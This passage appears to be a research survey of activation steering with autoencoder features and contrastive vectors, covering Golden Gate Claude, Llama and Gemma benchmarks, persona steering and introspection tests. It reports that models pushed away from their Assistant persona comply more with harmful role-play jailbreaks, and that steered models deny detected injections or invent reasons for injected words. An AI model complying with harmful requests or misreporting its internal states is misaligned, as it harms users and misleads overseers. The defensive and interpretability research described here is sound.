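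The demonstration's clamping strength is also hard to determine, because Anthropic's announcement gives no value and no figure has turned up elsewhere. It may have used a value close to the 10 in the paper's example, where the model also identified itself as the bridge. But Anthropic may have chosen a different value for a public chatbot, which had to handle a much wider range of prompts. Anthropic has not disclosed the layer either, and dlouapre, who later tried the same idea with the Eiffel Tower in an open model, knew of no public reproduction.

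### Twenty-nine features from −20 to 20

In October 2024, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering*, a more systematic study of the same model by Esin Durmus and colleagues. It covers 29 features, most of them related to social bias or political views. The team tested nine values of what they call the steering factor, within a range of −20 to 20 that they describe as arbitrary.

The team measured capability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They measured social bias with BBQ, a question-answering test covering nine kinds of stereotype, and with questions a language model had written about abortion and immigration. They estimated each result from ten sampled answers per question, which made the curves noisy, especially around a factor of 0.

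For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU was highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. PubMedQA accuracy followed a similar pattern for most features. At the extremes, steering sometimes made the model unusable. The researchers had not expected such different features to share a usable range.

The agreement between features may be less exact than it looks. Nine values spread over a range of 40 are 5 apart on average, so a feature that began to do damage at 6 could look much like one that began at 9. The result still suggests that the clamping in the most famous examples from May reduced the model's capability. The examples at 5 are at the edge of the range in which capability held, while the bridge at 10 and the hatred feature at 20 are well outside it. The bridge feature was not among the 29, but if it behaved as they did, the model that identified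 itself as a bridge would also have done worse on exam questions.

The meaning of a steering factor in this study is not entirely clear. The October post describes the method as adding a constant along the feature's direction, but refers readers to the May paper for details, and that paper describes clamping. The difference matters most at a factor of 0, because adding nothing leaves the model unsteered, while clamping to 0 switches the feature off wherever it would have been active. The study uses 0 as its baseline, which fits addition better.

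The difference between clamping and addition matters less at a factor of 5. If the factor is a multiple of the feature's maximum activation, as in the May paper, clamping changes the activation by at most a fifth less than addition does, so the usable range should end at roughly the same factor under either method.

### One sentence at factors of 0, 5 and 12

For one feature, awareness of gender bias in professions, *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) gives the model's answers to the same prompt at three steering strengths. The model had to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and".

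At a factor of 0, the model wrote six completions, five of which referred to the nurse as a woman and one as a man. It then wrote that it had given a range of neutral examples because there was no further context.

At a strength of 5, the model gave a single completion, in which "she answered politely". It then explained that "she" is a common convention because nursing has historically been a female-dominated field, and that there are also many male nurses. The May paper reports much the same response to this prompt with the same feature clamped, but doesn't give the strength.

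At 12, the model began with "Hi there" and talked about elementary teaching, another field that women have long dominated. It never completed the sentence or mentioned a nurse. It wrote as "we", as if it were part of a group trying to bring more men into early education, and ended with a misspelt question. The text is repetitive and slightly contradictory, but still mostly grammatical.

With the feature clamped to 5, the model does what the user asked and adds a comment on gender. The answer at 12 differs in kind because it drops both the task and the profession in the question, which "more discussion of gender at work" would not explain. As clamping gets stronger, the answers also become irrelevant well before they become ungrammatical, much as the pretzel recipe did.

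The new subject seems related to the natural texts that activate this feature most strongly, which include one about most school teachers being women and others about nurses, dental hygienists and programmers. At 12 the model may simply be writing the kind of text in which the feature is usually active, with little influence from the prompt. Or it may never have processed the prompt properly, since the steering also applied to the user's words. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and suggests steering only the response in future work, which would separate the two explanations.

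The example has one answer at each strength and none between 5 and 12, so it cannot show whether the change was sudden or how often it would recur. It also shows little about pronouns, because the single completion at 5 uses "she", as do most of the completions listed at 0.

Anthropic also suggests that large additive pushes may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. This fits the earlier conjecture that one feature rises without the features that normally accompany it. As one alternative, the team proposes multiplying features that are already active, which would keep the pattern of active features closer to one produced by real text. Unlike the bridge demonstration, however, this method could not bring up a subject whose features were inactive.

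### Effects on other subjects

Even within the range where capability held, clamping a feature could change answers on seemingly unrelated subjects. Moving the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Anthropic warns that the label "gender bias awareness" describes the texts that activate the feature and does not predict its effect on the output. The nurse example shows how awareness of a stereotype might raise the bias score. At 5, the model discusses the stereotype thoughtfully but also uses it to justify calling the nurse "she".

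The political questions gave larger effects. The changes below, in percentage points, are between factors of −5 and 5:

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | About −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |
| Immigrants taking jobs from native workers | Not given | 3.9 (direction not given) |

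The pro-life feature changed the answers on immigration over five times as much as the immigration feature did. The researchers suggest that the underlying concepts may be correlated in the model.

The neutrality feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic interprets as neutrality on the issue. If each question had two options, a model choosing at random would also score 50%. The steered model's accuracy on the capability tests makes a general breakdown unlikely, but the score could reflect either a balanced view or indifference to the question.

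Some broad effects were useful. Steering either the neutrality and impartiality feature or the multiple-perspectives feature tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a steering factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. Steering the neutrality feature reduced accuracy somewhat.

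Off-target effects are not peculiar to steering, as a small comparison with ordinary prompts shows. Durmus and colleagues gave the model written instructions about its views on abortion, then asked it about both abortion and immigration:

| View in the instructions | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly pro-abortion rights | 13% | 41% |
| Generally pro-abortion rights | 13% | 16% |
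| Mixed feelings | 47% | 34% |
| Generally anti-abortion | 83% | 51% |
| Strongly anti-abortion | 68% | 48% |

The instructions did not mention immigration, yet they changed the model's answers about it by up to 35 points. So part of the pro-life feature's effect probably comes from political associations the model already has, which a cleaner feature would not remove. Stronger wording did not always have a stronger effect either. The model chose fewer anti-abortion answers when told to oppose abortion in all circumstances than when told to oppose it in general.

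## How wide is the usable range in open models, and why do studies disagree?

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic published scattered examples and a sweep of nine widely spaced settings. With an open model, anyone can run the same prompts at every strength. A 2025 attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. The model talked about the tower, but only over a narrow range of strengths. Its text broke down well below five to ten times the maximum activation, the range common in the work on Claude.

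### One feature in Llama

The researchers looked in the middle of the network, where they expected to find abstract concepts, and found only one clear candidate at layer 15, feature 21576. They first steered it by hand on Neuronpedia. When they asked for ideas for starting a business, a coefficient of 8 had no obvious effect, apart from a possible hint of French food and culture. At 11, the model clearly mentioned the tower. But a coefficient that works for one prompt can be useless for another, and at 11 the model answered "Who are you?" with repetitive gibberish. Above 20, or about four times the feature's maximum activation, the output was almost always gibberish.

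The researchers then ran a sweep on 50 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of about 800 everyday instructions, with answers of up to 256 tokens. A second model, GPT-OSS, scored each answer from 0 to 2 for concept inclusion, instruction following and fluency. They added three automatic measures: how improbable the unsteered model found the text, what share of its three-token sequences were repeats, and whether it contained "eiffel". The curves fall into three ranges:

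| Coefficient | Concept inclusion | Instruction following and fluency | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Zero | Close to 2, as without steering | Minimal |
| Around half the activation length | Rises | Fall rather abruptly | Rises |
| High | Falls again | Fall to zero | Patterns such as "E E E E E" |

The researchers describe the best setting both as half the activation length, which is a coefficient of about 7.5, and as about twice the feature's maximum activation, which would be 9.5. These differ slightly, but both put the relative strength between 0.5 and 0.65. At the best setting in the sweep, concept inclusion was about 0.75, instruction following 1.5 and fluency 1.0.

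At high strengths, the model no longer names the tower. The "E" it repeats is presumably a remnant of "Eiffel", but a reader could not recognise the tower from it. Concept inclusion therefore follows the same inverted U that Bas and Novak found for personas, probably for the same reason.

Results also varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. At any given coefficient, some answers were good and others failed completely. The usable range is therefore narrow partly because the same coefficient is used for every prompt. If each prompt has its own usable range, a coefficient that works for most prompts has to lie where many of those ranges overlap.

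### More than half the answers failed

The researchers tested the best coefficient on 400 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Concept inclusion averaged 1.03, instruction following 1.35 and fluency 0.78, and 27% of the three-token sequences were repeats. For comparison, they told the unsteered model in the system prompt to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. With that instruction, fluency averaged 1.55. The harmonic mean of the three scores was 1.67 with the instruction and 0.44 with steering.

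The average of 0.44 mostly reflects outright failures. An answer's harmonic mean is 0 if any of its three scores is 0, and at least 1 otherwise, so at least 56% of the steered answers must have scored 0 on something. This can't be seen from the separate averages of 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78, whose harmonic mean is 1.00. Even at its best setting, steering produced a mixture of acceptable answers and failures. The researchers later give a failure rate of about 20%, presumably after the improvements described below.

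One improvement came from changing how the model chose its words, with the steering unchanged. The researchers lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, which makes the model favour its most likely tokens more. They also added a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the score of every token the model has already generated. Repetition fell, and fluency and instruction following improved without any loss of concept inclusion. The strength at which text becomes unusable therefore depends partly on the sampling method. Wu and colleagues decided against a repetition penalty for their own benchmark because it often doesn't resemble normal use.

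### Steering eight features at once

The researchers suspected that one feature was not enough to activate the whole concept. They found 19 Eiffel Tower features in the seven layers with available autoencoders, and chose the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Testing every combination of eight coefficients would have taken too long, so they used Bayesian optimisation, which estimates the score from noisy trials and uses the estimate to choose the next setting to try.

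Steering two or eight features was only marginally better than steering one. Fluency and instruction following improved, but concept inclusion fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the features may be redundant, since those at layers 15 and 19 respond to several of the same texts. The search may also have missed the best combination because the scores were noisy.

This experiment doesn't test Anthropic's conjecture that a clamp must be strong because it raises one feature without the others that usually activate with it. The Eiffel Tower team kept only features that clearly referred to the tower and discarded those for Paris, for towers in general and for landmarks in big cities. The features that usually activate with the bridge feature were mostly of that broader kind. The experiment shows that several features for the same thing add little to one another, but not what would happen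 if the tower feature rose together with the features for Paris and landmarks.

### Five hundred concepts in Gemma

A single feature may be unusually good or bad. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of four sites, layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter version. For each concept they tried 14 steering factors on ten instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the best factor and the other five to test it. The average scores, again on a scale from 0 to 2, were low for features:

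| Method | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect and to steer towards a concept | 0.543 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

If the scores combine as they do in the Eiffel Tower experiment, an average of 0.165 means that at most one steered answer in six scored above zero. The Eiffel Tower feature did better, but researchers had picked it by hand, and it comes from a different model. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically written feature labels. They acknowledge that these labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas, which accounts for at least part of the poor result.

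Their curves, like the Eiffel Tower sweep, show responses getting worse as steering gets stronger, with instruction following falling steadily for every method. The results for concept inclusion match only partly. In the earlier layer of each model, it rose and then fell, as in Llama, but in the later layer it more or less kept rising throughout the range tested.

The difference may depend on which word the model ends up repeating. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov steered a feature for hair at layer 22 of Gemma in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025). At a moderate strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd with messy hair. At a high strength, it wrote "She saw a hair hair hair" and kept repeating the word. This text has broken down as badly as the Llama text, but it still contains the concept. A judge told to ignore grammar and coherence could give it some credit, but would give none to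 "E E E E E".

### Does clamping work better than adding?

The Eiffel Tower researchers found that clamping was better, and Wu and colleagues found that it was worse on average:

| Model and layer | Addition | Clamping |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.177 | 0.063 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.151 | 0.061 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.126 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.120 |

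The gap is much smaller in the larger model. At layer 31, clamping matched or beat addition on about half of the concepts, with a win rate of 49.2% when ties count as half. The one-sided clamp, which never lowers a feature, did no better than the ordinary one on average.

The size of the gap in the smaller model is puzzling, because clamping and addition do the same thing where a feature is inactive, and most features are inactive on most tokens. Wu and colleagues also report what they call an odd trend, in which very small clamping values had much the same effect as very large ones. Both put more of the concept in the output and made the model follow the instruction less closely, even though a clamp at 0.4 times the maximum should be a mild intervention.

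A possible cause is how they calculate the feature's current value. The formula in their appendix leaves out the step that turns negative encoder outputs into zero. If the code left it out too, an inactive feature could have a current value of, say, −20. Clamping it to 5 would shift the activation by 25 instead of 5. Even the weakest clamps would cause large shifts, and their size would vary from token to token. The formula may be shorthand, in which case the gap needs another explanation.

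In Llama, the researchers clamped the feature at the same coefficient that had worked best for addition. Concept inclusion rose, both in the judge's score and in the count of "eiffel", and the other measures did not get worse. The researchers suggest that clamping might counteract "suppressor" features that keep the Eiffel Tower concept from becoming fully active. But at the same coefficient, clamping changes the activations no more than addition does, and often less. Their other suggestion, that clamping prevents extreme activations, fits this better, but if that were the full explanation, fluency should also have improved, and it did not.

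Neither experiment shows which method is better in general. The Llama comparison covers one feature at one coefficient. The Gemma comparison covers hundreds of concepts with the best factor for each, but its clamping results are strange. Neither experiment includes a model with more than 9 billion parameters.

### Features that recognise a concept but can't produce it

Arad and colleagues argue that autoencoders did badly in Gemma largely because researchers steered the wrong features. Labels usually describe the text that activates a feature, but a feature that recognises a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. Feature 9508 at layer 8, for example, is active on the word "primary" but has no usable range for steering. At low and medium strengths it had no visible effect on the text, and at a high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary".

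To find features that do affect the output, they first list the 20 tokens that rank highest when they project a feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary. They then steer strongly with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether one of those tokens becomes much more likely. The feature's output score is the size of that increase, weighted by the token's rank. The "primary" feature scores 0.000005 and the hair feature 0.81. High scores are rare in the first half of the network and become common in the last third.

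In layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average considerably:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, as Arad and colleagues measured them | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
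| Instruction in the prompt, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement from filtering, but they compare their filtered scores with the lower scores from the original benchmark. Compared with their own unfiltered scores, the filter multiplied the average by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

The rest of the gain was there before they filtered anything. They attribute it to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge, and they did use a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o mini. The scoring method described in their appendix may be another reason. They average each of the three scores over a concept's five test answers and then take the harmonic mean, whereas the original benchmark takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages. Averaging first can never lower the result and often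 raises it, because a zero on one score no longer reduces that answer's whole contribution to zero. In the Eiffel Tower evaluation, the same answers would score 1.00 with averaging first and 0.44 with the benchmark's method.

The filter also removes concepts from the test. In a random sample of features from all layers, a threshold of just 0.01 excluded about 60% of them. The filtered average covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the average for ReFT-r1 covers all 500. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that no feature for it passes.

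The best strength also varied across the examples that Arad and colleagues published, from 1.6 for a feature about crime to 4 for one about profiles and 6 for one about activism. These strengths are multiples of the activation of whichever feature is most active on the prompt, rather than of the steered feature's own maximum, so they can't be compared directly with the 5 or 10 used for Claude.

### Better labels

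*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) is a more ambitious reply, and its subtitle claims that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. A feature that is active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" gets the label "baseball". They discarded rare tags and features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

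They then clamped each feature in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma at 20 values from 100 to 575, on 20 instructions. With labels from several of the forums, the overall score roughly matched the original benchmark's LoRA result of about 0.6 for this model. This was higher than the score for contrastive vectors and much higher than the original feature scores, but lower than the score for prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. The subtitle therefore holds for only some of the baselines.

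As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen put 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels through the same evaluation and got scores close to the original benchmark's. The clamping method and the choice of strengths therefore can't explain the improvement. Features that the new procedure selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the features were better as well as their descriptions. The output score made only a modest difference.

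They also chose a separate strength for each feature, and say the original benchmark used one value for all features. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the factor independently for every concept, so the two studies probably did not differ in this way.

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the judges. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered a feature for ornithology, the model described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this 0 for concept inclusion. It also gave 0 to a restaurant tip calculation in which the model multiplied gold medals by silver ones. Either answer would count as a complete failure in the harmonic mean, although the feature had plainly taken effect. The judge in the Eiffel Tower study also sometimes rejected references to Paris or to a large metal structure.

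The steered answers vary in how far they depart from the request. With a feature for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. With a feature for China, it answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. Both answers are readable and contain the concept, but most definitions of the usable range would include only the alcohol answer.

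Jørgensen and Hansen report that the method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well when they used Llama Scope, a published set of autoencoders for that model family. The Eiffel Tower researchers had partial success with the same model and a different set of autoencoders. The quality of the autoencoders may therefore matter as well as the choice of feature, although one hand-picked feature is weak evidence for that.

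### Why could Claude take ten times the maximum?

The Eiffel Tower researchers could not explain how Anthropic had used such high values without breaking the text. Part of the difference comes from the standard of evidence. Anthropic later described its first steering experiments on Claude as qualitative. A chosen example at a factor of 10 shows that a readable answer was possible, whereas the average in Llama includes every failure. When Anthropic measured capability, it found a sharp drop outside factors of −5 to 5. But a factor of 5 would already produce gibberish almost every time in Llama, so the standard of evidence does not explain the whole difference.

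Model size is an obvious possible reason why studies disagree. Braun and colleagues found that larger models stayed coherent at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones, but they used contrastive vectors, and the evidence for features is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' results, the average score for clamping roughly doubled from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, from 0.062 to 0.123, while the score for addition barely changed, from 0.164 to 0.166. These scores were measured at the best steering factor, so they don't show how strongly each model could be steered before its output degraded. In a small test of Auto Steer, a tool that selects features automatically, Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters both lost coherence. No experiment has steered features for the same concept in small and large models at equal relative strength.

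Both replies to the Gemma benchmark show that the choice of feature matters, and Anthropic had millions of features to choose from and published cases that worked. However, the replies tested whether better features raise the best score, not whether they let the model stay coherent at a higher multiple of the maximum. Even the bridge feature was less specific than its name suggests. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that Anthropic's own metric rated the text at the feature's median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. That could help explain why Claude needed a strong clamp before it wrote about the bridge, but not why its text stayed coherent under one.

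The third candidate is the ratio of a feature's maximum activation to the length of the activations around it. This ratio is about 0.32 for the Eiffel Tower feature. If it were 0.05 for the bridge feature, ten times that feature's maximum would give a relative strength of 0.5, which is where Llama began to mention the tower. The two models would then respond at about the same relative strength, and Claude would look more robust only because its steering was measured in multiples of the feature's maximum.

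A smaller ratio would explain why both ends of the range are higher in Claude, because it would raise both limits by the same factor, while greater robustness alone would raise only the upper one. Claude's features usually had to be set above their natural maximum to have an interesting effect, often at five times that level, and the model still wrote grammatical text with at least one feature at 20 times its maximum. In Llama, the effect appeared at a little under twice the maximum, and the text had almost always broken down by about four times.

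Nobody has tested this explanation. Outsiders can't calculate the ratio for Claude, but they can for an open model such as Llama or Gemma. Researchers could take features with large and small ratios from the same layer and steer with each one at increasing strengths on the same prompts. If the ratio is responsible, the text should break down at very different multiples of the features' maximum activations but at similar relative strengths.

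## At what strength does a model begin to describe itself differently?

A steered model's answer can reflect the steered concept in three ways. The model may talk about the concept, for example by suggesting a business selling Eiffel Tower souvenirs. It may speak as the concept, as Claude 3 Sonnet did when it claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. Or it may report that something is influencing it, for example by saying that a thought about towers seems out of place. All three could get the same concept inclusion score, but only the last two change how the model describes itself.

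### The same feature on two prompts

The hand tests with the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama show that a new identity doesn't always need stronger steering than a new topic:

| Coefficient | Multiple of maximum activation | Relative strength | "Who are you?" | "Give me some ideas for starting a business" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7 | 0.53 | Claims to be a large metal structure | No obvious effect |
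| 11 | 2.3 | 0.73 | Repetitive gibberish | Clearly mentions the tower |

At a strength of 8, the model already described itself as having a new identity, although its business advice had hardly changed. The examples from Claude 3 Sonnet suggested that other behaviour changes before self-description, but they used different features and prompts.

The difference is probably due to the prompt. In an answer to "Who are you?", the words after "I am" set the subject, and the model builds on them. A list of business ideas can continue in many sensible ways that have nothing to do with towers, so the steering has more alternatives to overcome. However, these tests were informal, and the identity could have changed at any coefficient up to 8.

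### Steering away from the Assistant

Steering with the tower feature gives the model a new identity as well as disturbing the old one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead steered along a direction that measures how far a model is from its usual character. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer questions in 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average activation across roles from the average when the model answered as itself. The result is a contrastive vector pointing towards the model's default persona, the Assistant.

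To test how a model identifies itself, the team chose 50 roles similar to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. An unsteered model told to be a lawyer usually still calls itself a language model that can give legal help. Each role had four system prompts and five questions, such as "What is your name?", for a total of 1,000 combinations. The team steered every token position at a middle layer and scaled the vector to the average activation length there, so their strengths are relative to that average. A second model judged whether each answer came from the Assistant, a human, a nonhuman character or a mystical speaker.

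With moderate steering away from the Assistant, the models fully adopted their assigned roles. Without steering, Qwen in the role of an economist named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it when asked where it came from. With steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, the steered model described itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama was the most likely to give up its Assistant identity, and the characters it adopted were evenly split between human and nonhuman. Gemma's were more often nonhuman, while Qwen's were mostly human.

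Extreme steering also changed the models' style. Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. Qwen often kept inventing human lives, but its debugger persona now called itself C-17 and prayed to "the god of the code". A stronger commitment to the debugger role would not explain the prayer, so this is a change in kind rather than degree. It appears at a higher steering strength than the change of identity, and the model still writes sentences at both strengths.

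The economist persona must come from the system prompt, because nothing in the vector refers to economists. The steering seems to remove the model's tendency to add that it is an AI, and the vector may also produce the mystical style. The roles furthest from the Assistant include bards, ghosts and prophets, and a strong push in their direction might make any speaker sound like them. If so, a vector built from a list with more roles like accountant and fewer like ghost might produce a different style at very high strength.

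Models also move along this direction without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Lu and colleagues also had models answer one question in a role and then gave them a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in the three models. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant.

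The team's remedy, activation capping, is a one-sided clamp. For a vector v of length 1 and a limit τ, it changes the activation to

h′ = h − min(h·v − τ, 0)v

Here h·v is how far the activation lies along the Assistant direction, and τ is the lowest value the clamp allows. The best τ was the 25th percentile of the values in the team's collection of ordinary and role-playing answers. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, reduced harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. Unlike the steering that produced the mystical prose, capping never moves an activation beyond a value the model reaches in ordinary use.

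### Asking the model whether it notices

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models report being steered, which neither the tower nor the economist example involves. He told several of Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The "thoughts" were contrastive vectors. For "dust", he took the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about dust." and subtracted the average activation for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the word.

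Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, and about equally well. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one. A strength of 2 means twice the length of the concept vector, so these strengths can't be compared with the Eiffel Tower coefficients.

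Below the best strengths, the model typically said that it detected nothing. Above them, it talked about the injected concept but stopped reporting that it had detected one. With "vegetables" injected, it said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and with "dust", it described a speck of dust as if it could see one. At still higher strengths, the text was often garbled. The model also missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others.

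The model could also talk about an injected concept while denying any influence. With "ocean" injected, it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In some trials with the vector injected at a later layer, the model denied detecting anything, then used the injected word, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer. Lindsey doesn't count these trials as successes, because the model could have inferred from its own text that it was being steered.

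The explanation in the prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without it, injecting a concept at strength 2 raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept.

### Detection rates in open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two of the largest open models, using 821 concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a study with Lindsey among its authors, used Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts. The ranges below cover different layers:

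| Model | Strength | Detected an injection | Detected it and named the concept | False reports without injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 2 | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.5 to 6 | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 to 10 | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The rates for Qwen and Llama may make strong injections look more effective than they were. Lederman and Mahowald calculated these rates from coherent answers only, and coherence fell as strength increased. At some layers, they included strengths at which as few as 5% of answers were coherent. If 10% of answers were coherent and half of those reported an injection, the published rate would be 50%, although only 5% of all answers contained a report.

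The second row of the table shows how much the response to a given strength depends on training. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having internal states. When they removed a direction that helps the model refuse, detection at the same strength rose almost sixfold. A model can also deny an injection that was strong enough to affect its processing. In trials where the model denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers lowered it again.

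Training also affects whether a model can tell if there has been an injection. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials both with and without one. Another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, could first tell the difference after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

### Is the model only producing the likeliest words?

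A new self-description might not be evidence of how a model represents itself. Lindsey gives the example of a model that is steered towards the word "love" and asked what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the steering then makes "love" the most likely next word. The answer is accurate, but the model could have given it without first registering anything about its own state.

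This explanation seems sufficient for the Eiffel Tower, since an answer to the question naturally begins with "I am" and the steering makes words about the tower more likely. It also works for the economist from São Paulo, since a human biography is the natural continuation once the model is less likely to say that it is an AI. In both cases, the model speaks as someone or something else, but this is weak evidence that it represents itself differently.

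The "yes" answers to Lindsey's question about injected thoughts are harder to explain this way, because there is no obvious reason a vector for "dust" would make "yes" more likely. Since the injection might make the model say yes to any question, Lindsey also injected the same vectors before unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in affirmative answers.

Lederman and Mahowald also found little general bias towards "yes", but they found one on questions that resembled the experiment. At many layers, Qwen reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. At one of the layers where it reported injections in itself more often, at a strength of 6, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At these layers, it reported its own injection more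 often than it gave either of these answers, so the bias doesn't explain all of those reports, but it probably explains some.

A similar control in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) is less convincing. It compares the detection question with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at coefficients from 5 to 250. Across settings, the balance between "yes" and "no" on one question correlated at 0.999 with the balance on the other. The paper takes this as evidence against a general bias, but a general bias would make the two answers move together. The average balance on the arithmetic question was also close to zero, which by the paper's definition means that "yes" and "no" were about equally likely. An unimpaired model would strongly favour "no".

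A model might also claim to detect a thought to have an excuse to mention the concept. To test this, Lindsey invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials, close to the original rate. Macar and colleagues told models that they would be penalised for naming any concept. Detection remained moderate, with no false reports.

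The evidence that models can name the injected concept is weaker. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the injected concept was. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often at middle and late layers. This suggests that the correct word often appears because continued steering makes it likely, as in the example about love, while the initial "yes" seems to have a different cause.

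In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" before the word appeared, the model more often called it intentional, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. If steering only made bread a likelier topic, the later injection should have had the same effect. The model's account of its intention therefore seems to depend on its activations before the word appeared.

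### Does the model detect the injection or just something unusual?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the initial "yes" refers to. In Lindsey's test, every injection also puts the model in an unusual state, so a "yes" could refer to either. They added trials that steered the model only through the prompt, with text such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, on which Lindsey's result had been reproduced, often reported an injection in these trials too.

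That mistake could be excused because the models had no answer available that named the prompt as the cause, but they still failed when Singh and colleagues added one. Llama performed near chance and tended to answer that someone had altered its activations, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularities. They don't claim that the models lack introspection, and they could not test Claude in this way.

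Lindsey also suggests that the mechanism may be anomaly detection, so the disagreement is partly about whether anomaly detection counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues describe an extreme case, a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length. The program would reliably detect strong injections without representing its own state in any richer sense.

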